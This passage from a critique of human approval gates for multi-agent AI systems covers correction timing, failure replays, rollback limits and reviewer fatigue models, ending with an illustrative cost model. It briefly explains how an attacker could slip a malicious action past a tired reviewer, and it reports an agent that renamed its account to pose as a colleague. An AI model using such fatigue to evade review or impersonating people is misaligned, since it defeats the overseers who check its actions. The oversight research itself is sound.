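| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The tool tasks took only 6 to 20 actions. In these tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through nearly doubled the success rate, while learning it at 70% made no difference. In code repair, even a correction at 90% was better than none. According to the paper's summary, a correction after the midpoint does worse than no correction at all, but the code-repair results contradict that. Most of these figures come from only 18 to 28 cases, so small differences between rows mean little.

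Late corrections did waste work. On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, up to 21.7% of the actions before a correction at the 90% point were unnecessary, compared with none before a correction at the 10% point. This waste is small for the vendor summary but grows as more work depends on the mistake.

A designer can't count on agents to ask at the right time. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but with a plan gate, a human confirms the goal early whether or not the agent asks.

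### Why "decisive step" labels are weak evidence

Some test sets label the "decisive step" in each failed run, which might help show where a gate belongs. If that step usually came last, late gates would look sufficient. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that always naming the last step as decisive is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that range only for three groups of customer-service runs in which the agents mostly gave up. On Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs, the best rule that used only a step's position was right 12% to 16% of the time.

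When an agent gives up, the task is often still possible, so no single step made failure unavoidable. The label marks where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 customer-service failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). Such steps tended to come mid-run, and on those 66 failures the last-step rule did little better than chance.

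Labels can also mark different things. In 37 of 88 runs from Who&When, Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive. The annotators had looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Wang and colleagues looked for the step where the error began. A designer placing a gate needs to know at which steps a correction would still have worked, and there may be several.

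### Replaying a failure with one action changed

ReplayRCA measures this by trying the correction. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they handled late-delivery refunds and product recalls. The test works like this:

1. A model reads the complete record of a failed run, then chooses one step and a replacement action.
2. The system restores the office to its exact state just before that step and runs the replacement.
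3. The same agent continues alone. The system repeats this five times and records how often the agent succeeds.
4. The system does the same five times with the agent's original action.

The score subtracts the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement, because an agent may succeed on a second try without help.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, with an average of 66 steps per run. They chose failures that the agents tended to repeat and seldom recovered from when restarted. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the weakest by 32.3, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

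In one failed run, the agent issued a customer's refunds, then sent an inadequate e-mail at step 43 of 44. Seven models replaced that e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in all five tries, compared with one in five with the original. Another model instead changed the refund amount at step 42, and the agent failed all five tries, although it succeeded in three of five with the original refund. A human reviewer who edits the wrong action can do similar harm.

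Canale and Soulis also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step of every run. Its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. By the last step, any wrong refund had already gone out, and one new action often couldn't make up for it.

Yet when models chose to repair the last step themselves, the agent succeeded 90% of the time. Most of those runs lacked only a final action, such as an e-mail to the customer. Repairs in the first quarter of a run gained 47.1 points and those in the third quarter gained 26.8, but the models chose different steps for different failures, so the timing of the repair may not explain the gap. The results don't support a general rule that earlier repairs are better, or that repairs can wait until the end.

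### Recognising a mistake before it is permanent

A reviewer at a gate doesn't know whether the run will fail. ReplayRCA's live track tests models under that condition. A supervisor model sees the run so far before every refund, cancellation, e-mail or stock change, and before the agent declares the task complete. Each run had about 17 of these checkpoints, and the supervisor could replace only one action per run. The test mixed the 62 failed runs with 25 successful ones.

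GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures afterwards but was the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same 62 failures, it gained 45.2 points when repairing them afterwards and 30.6 when supervising live. Three other models were tested both ways, and none showed a clear difference between the two.

As a supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have intervened too early. In 40% of the failed runs, it intervened before the step it identified in hindsight. 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading the order, the agent could still issue the wrong refund, and the supervisor had already used its only intervention. A gate on the refund itself would have shown the actual amount.

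These results may not carry over to people reviewing a team of agents. The supervisors were models, each run had a single worker agent, and all the tasks were simulated office work. One small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The supervisors also couldn't explain a correction to the agent, as a person at a gate usually can.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what automatic checkers can detect before, during and after a run. On coding runs, one checker that read the first quarter of the record scored 0.74 at telling future failures from successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that used only the size of that quarter scored 0.79. Failed runs tended to be shorter, so their first quarters were shorter too. A live monitor couldn't use this clue because it wouldn't know how long the run would last. On customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 even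 with the complete record.

Models also struggled to identify the decisive step after a run had failed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 read records of failed runs and named the step labelled as decisive in 45% to 50% of them, though some of their other answers may also have been reasonable.

It is therefore risky to let the system run until a monitor predicts trouble. The vendor system doesn't need a prediction, because the policy worker has already recorded the missing approval.

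### When undoing stops working

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's knowledge from the agent's effects on the outside world. The system can always roll back the knowledge by deleting part of the agent's context, but it can reverse only some of the effects.

A rollback may not help even when nothing has left the system. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a policy, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have corrected the account name.

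*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the change. An e-mail to a partner, for example, no longer meets the third condition once it arrives.

Other people's later work can also make an action harder to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then added legitimate work. Restoring the saved copy removed both. A program that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A reversible change can therefore become harder to undo during a long wait for approval.

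Designers can't easily sort tools into reversible and irreversible, either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. They rated 203 as more severe than read-only and put 115 of those in the most severe class. But when one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 and gave 67 a more severe rating. Many of the differences depended on who might have seen the change or who could reverse it. Few systems can rely on rollback, since only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed offered any form of it.

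If a worker in the vendor system overwrites the project folder, the user can restore a saved copy until a colleague starts editing the new files.

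## How much a reviewer can judge, and where to spend it

A gate that covers every route and comes in time still depends on the reviewer, whose attention is limited. Each approval the designer adds leaves less attention for the others.

### Four oversight strategies on live websites

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents that operate websites much as a person would. They compared four strategies, which differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved. They measured how often the agent took problematic actions and how often users corrected those actions once they were visible.

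Strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their success in correcting them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. Whether users stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision.

This favours plan gates in a way that a catch rate wouldn't measure, because agreeing on a plan may prevent some mistakes. It also suggests that adding controls won't help much if the screen doesn't show people when to use them. With 48 people and four strategies, though, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement in corrections.

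### When more requests make a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions a person should see. The program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run at once and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more requests. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

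where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20% at request 65, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
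|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, even a tired reviewer is better than none, because at the lowest point of the curve the reviewer still stops one in five dangerous actions. Review becomes less effective when harmless requests use up the reviewer's best attention before a dangerous action arrives.

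No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed curve. The modelled reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The modelled reviewer also never recovers, though a real one could take a break. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous. In ordinary work almost every request is harmless, so a reviewer would see far more routine requests before each dangerous one. The shape of the result is believable, but the percentages don't predict how a real gate would perform.

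An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. If the program sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions are enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 routine actions. Turan assumed a reviewer capacity of 25 for these figures.

Choosing which requests to drop is difficult. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real colleagues might agree more often, but a company still has to decide whose tolerance for risk sets the threshold.

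In a multi-agent system, adding agents also adds actions to review. Reid and colleagues call the result "oversight saturation" and warn that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

### Sixty approvals compared with five

A simple model can show how visibility, fatigue and timing combine. **It is illustrative, and every input is an assumption, not a measurement.** Suppose a run has probability p of containing a fault that would cause harm h. A gate makes the fault visible with probability v, and the reviewer stops a visible fault with probability r(n) at the nth request of the run. The fault therefore gets past that gate with probability 1 − v·r(n), and the expected loss per run is

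p·h × ∏(1 − vᵢ·r(nᵢ)) + cost of review time.

The product includes only the gates that the run passes before the harm occurs. The inputs are:

- **Fault:** p is 0.05 and h is $10,000, so a run without gates loses $500 on average.
- **First design:** a person approves all 60 tool calls, at 20 seconds each.
- **Second design:** a person approves one plan (4 minutes), three selected handoffs (2 minutes each) and the finished result before its release (10 minutes).
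- **Time:** both designs take 20 minutes, at $1 a minute.
- **Reviewer:** r(n) is 0.60 for the first ten requests, then falls by 0.01 with each request, to 0.10 at the sixtieth.

The reviewer's curve has the same shape as Turan's but starts lower. The 0.60 rate is close to what Yan's participants achieved over 18 prompts and well above the rate for Anthropic's testers. The table takes three faults from the vendor example and treats each as the only possible fault.

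| Fault | Where the 60 approvals show it (v) | Where the five approvals show it (v) | Loss with 60 | Loss with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner chooses the wrong partner | E-mail, request 60 (0.8) | Plan (0.8), final approval (0.8) | $480 | $155 |
| The supervisor calls the missing approval a formality | E-mail, request 60 (0.3) | One handoff (0.8), final approval (0.3) | $505 | $233 |
| A worker saves the draft to a folder the partner can open | Save, request 30 (0.8) | Nowhere before the harm | $360 | $520 |

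When the fault is a missing approval, only the last of 60 approval requests can catch it, and the fault gets past that request with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.97. With five requests, the fault has to get past a handoff gate that shows the policy finding, with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.52, and then the final approval, with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.82. It gets past both with probability 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.43, so the design with five requests stops 57% of these faults, compared with 3% for the design with 60.

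The ranking reverses for the folder mistake, because the partner may open the draft before anyone reviews the finished result. If the other two faults are equally common, the 60 approvals do better overall only when folder mistakes make up more than about 65% of all faults. The designer can also combine the two lists. Adding one tool-call gate for saves to shared folders to the second design cuts its loss from folder mistakes from $520 to $280 and takes 20 more seconds.

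In the model, most of the cost of each routine request after the tenth comes from mistakes the reviewer then misses. The request uses 33 cents of the reviewer's time, but it also lowers the chance of catching a visible mistake in the e-mail by one percentage point, which adds $4 to the expected loss in the wrong-partner case.

### When the ranking flips

The next table keeps the missing approval and changes what the reviewer can see and how much the reviewer tires.

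| Assumptions | Loss with 60 approvals | Loss with 5 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| As before | $505 | $233 |
| No fatigue: r stays at 0.60 | $430 | $233 |
| The e-mail request shows the policy finding (v = 0.9), but the handoff and final screens barely hint at it (v = 0.1 each) | $475 | $462 |
| Both changes | $250 | $462 |

Removing fatigue alone doesn't make the 60 approvals better, because the e-mail request still shows too little. With no fatigue and the original handoff and final screens, the e-mail request would need a visibility above 0.96 for the 60 approvals to do better. Improving that request alone isn't enough either while the reviewer is so tired. In the third row, the ranking reverses once the reviewer's catch rate at request 60 rises above about 13%.

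A designer who can't measure any of these numbers can still use the comparison. Sixty approvals work well if the reviewer stays alert and the relevant call shows what is wrong, while five work well if the three chosen handoffs include the right one and its screen shows the source finding. If the designer picks the wrong three, the most important 0.8 in the calculation becomes zero, and the loss from the missing approval rises from $233 to $430.

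The model omits the cost of wrongly rejecting good work, the cost of time that agents spend waiting, and the benefit of catching a mistake before other agents build on it. It also treats p as fixed, though the experiment on live websites suggests that agreeing on a plan might prevent some faults. If that lowered p from 5% to 4%, the five approvals would cost $191 instead of $233.

### When the same person misses the same fault twice

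As with two critics, multiplying the probabilities is safe only if the misses are independent, which is doubtful when the same user answers both requests. A user who has the wrong partner in mind will approve the plan and probably the finished e-mail too.

If misses at the two gates are independent, the wrong partner gets past both 27% of the time, and the loss is $155. If the misses always coincide, it gets past both 52% of the time, and the loss is $280. With a correlation of 0.5, the loss is about $218. The five approvals still beat the 60 here, but allowing for correlated misses always makes the comparison less favorable to the five, because the 60 approvals show each of these faults only once.

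A second approval would be more useful if the reviewer had different evidence or were a different person. In the vendor example, a user who doesn't know that external sharing needs a security review may miss the problem no matter how many times they review it, while a member of the security team would probably notice it the first time.

### Inspection stations on a production line

Manufacturers faced a similar problem long before language models. A product passes through several stages, any of which can introduce a defect. Inspection costs money, so the manufacturer has to decide where it is worth paying for.

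White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, considered batches that go through a series of manufacturing stages and a final inspection. At each stage, the factory can inspect any number of items and replace the defective ones. The model adds up the costs of inspection, replacement and undetected defects. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage.

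White assumed that inspectors find every defect they look at, but Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for imperfect inspection. They used dynamic programming, which starts at the last stage, finds the cheapest choice there for every possible state of the product, and works backwards. At most stages, one range of conditions calls for inspection and another doesn't, but they found that this pattern doesn't always hold, so a fixed cut-off can be wrong.

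Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems*, added inspectors whose error rates vary unpredictably. *Designing an optimal production system with inspection* (1991) chose inspection locations and capacity together. A designer who adds gates without asking how many requests the reviewer can handle skips the capacity decision.

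With agents too, a gate is worth having if the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. In the illustrative model, with no later gate, a two-minute handoff review that stops 48% of faults is worth its cost once the harm from a fault exceeds about $83. White's result is also a reason to question reviewing only a tenth of everything. Sampling can measure how many faults there are, but if a type of handoff is risky enough to need human review, the designer should have a reason for leaving nine out of ten unread.

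Other parts carry over less well. In these models, products move down a line, while agents can loop back, retry or take another route. A factory can estimate its defect rates because it makes many similar items, but a multi-agent system may do a different task each time. Factory defects do their damage mainly once the customer has the product, whereas an agent can do damage partway through a task, for example by sharing a folder. An agent may also respond to a rejection by trying something else.

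The biggest difference is fatigue, because the inspection plan itself can make a reviewer less accurate. Allowing for erratic error rates doesn't capture this effect. A designer could extend the method by tracking, at every stage, both the chance that the work contains a fault and the number of requests the reviewer has already answered. The best plan might then skip a worthwhile check early in the run to save the reviewer's attention for the e-mail.

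### What approving does to the person who approves

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage to reviewers outlasts tiredness, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer."

They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An agent's user must also pursue a goal while monitoring an agent that produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. In the vendor system, a user who hasn't redacted a contract for a year may no longer know where prices are easy to miss.

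Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and use them in training. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training will favour such plans, which will make careful review less likely. This can happen without the developer intending it.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, from writing with chatbots and from users' own accounts. It doesn't measure reviewers of agents over months, so a lasting loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but its size is unknown. It is easier to accept the paper's conclusion about design, that a company can't add a person to a system and assume their judgement will stay as good as it was on the first day.

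Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. An approval button provides only the chance to intervene. Without those conditions, the user may take the blame for a failure they had no practical way to prevent.

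### Oversight outside the gates

The interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues held with 17 developers show how much oversight happens away from approval prompts. The researchers found four kinds of work:

- **Control in advance:** developers write standing instructions, limit what the agent may use and list things it must never delete.
- **Joint planning:** they settle the design with the agent, divide the task into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves.
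- **Monitoring:** they watch the agent's steps and stop it if something looks wrong.
- **Later review:** they read the changes, run tests and ask for corrections.

Developers talked most about reviewing work afterward and rarely monitored agents live. When they did monitor, they mostly glanced at the record or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. Close monitoring mattered less on small tasks, because the agent soon finished and the developer could inspect the result.

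How much developers reviewed also depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Asking the agent for a correction meant more reading, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

To cope, some developers took shortcuts such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was right or skimming the agent's summary for anything odd. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake. Developers working with unfamiliar tools sometimes trusted the agent because they couldn't judge its work. One shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

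The interviews, from mid-2025, were with experienced users at well-resourced companies, most of whom worked for the same employer as the researchers. Passi is also an author of all three works in this critique, so the works aren't independent of one another. Still, the interviews show that a reviewer's attention budget should include work done before the run. An hour spent listing forbidden actions can protect every later run if a program enforces the list.

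Live monitoring is a poor substitute for well-placed approval gates, which at least stop the run while the person reads. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the page changed too quickly. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that following an agent's reasoning too closely made the user "more of a maintainer of AI".

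### Fewer requests, batches, rotation and planted faults

Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of requests, the most obvious response to fatigue, isn't enough. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them stopped less overreach, though they didn't feel any less in control. They took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing rules, compared with 142 for people who approved every action, a difference that could be due to chance.

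The result doesn't refute the fatigue models, because 18 short prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But the designer has to use the saved time to show the reviewer more evidence, or to give the decision to someone better qualified.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching, where an agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. This could reveal harm that no single call shows, such as moving a contract into a folder and then sharing the folder, but a fault can also get lost in a long list. In the illustrative model, replacing 60 separate requests with six batches of ten calls raises the catch rate for a visible fault in the last batch from 0.10 to 0.60. Batching therefore helps the reviewer catch the missing approval unless it lowers that fault's visibility from 0.3 to below 0.05. Any outside action in the batch would have to wait in an outbox until the review.

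Breaks and rotation give reviewers a chance to recover, even if they don't notice they are tired. None of the studies here tested their value for agent approvals. If two people each answered 30 of the 60 requests in the model, the loss from the missing approval would fall from $505 to $460. That is a small gain compared with the gain from choosing better gates, and the second person might know less about the first half of the run. Mitchell and colleagues also propose separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, such as the user of the vendor system who has a deadline.

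Planted faults have better support, at least as a way to measure how much reviewers catch. Anthropic used them in its experiment and found that testers stopped few of the dangerous commands. Planted faults may also work as training. Participants in the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed far more silent defects in the second round, after feedback on the first, though the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted fault should trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores if managers use them to judge performance.

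Rare approvals are hard to test this way. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If a user answers five requests per run and one in ten is planted, it would take 40 runs to reach 20 planted faults. At two or three vendor summaries a week, that would take about four months, so a company would do better to pool results from several users or hold a separate test session. In a live system, a program must also block the planted e-mail even if the user approves it.
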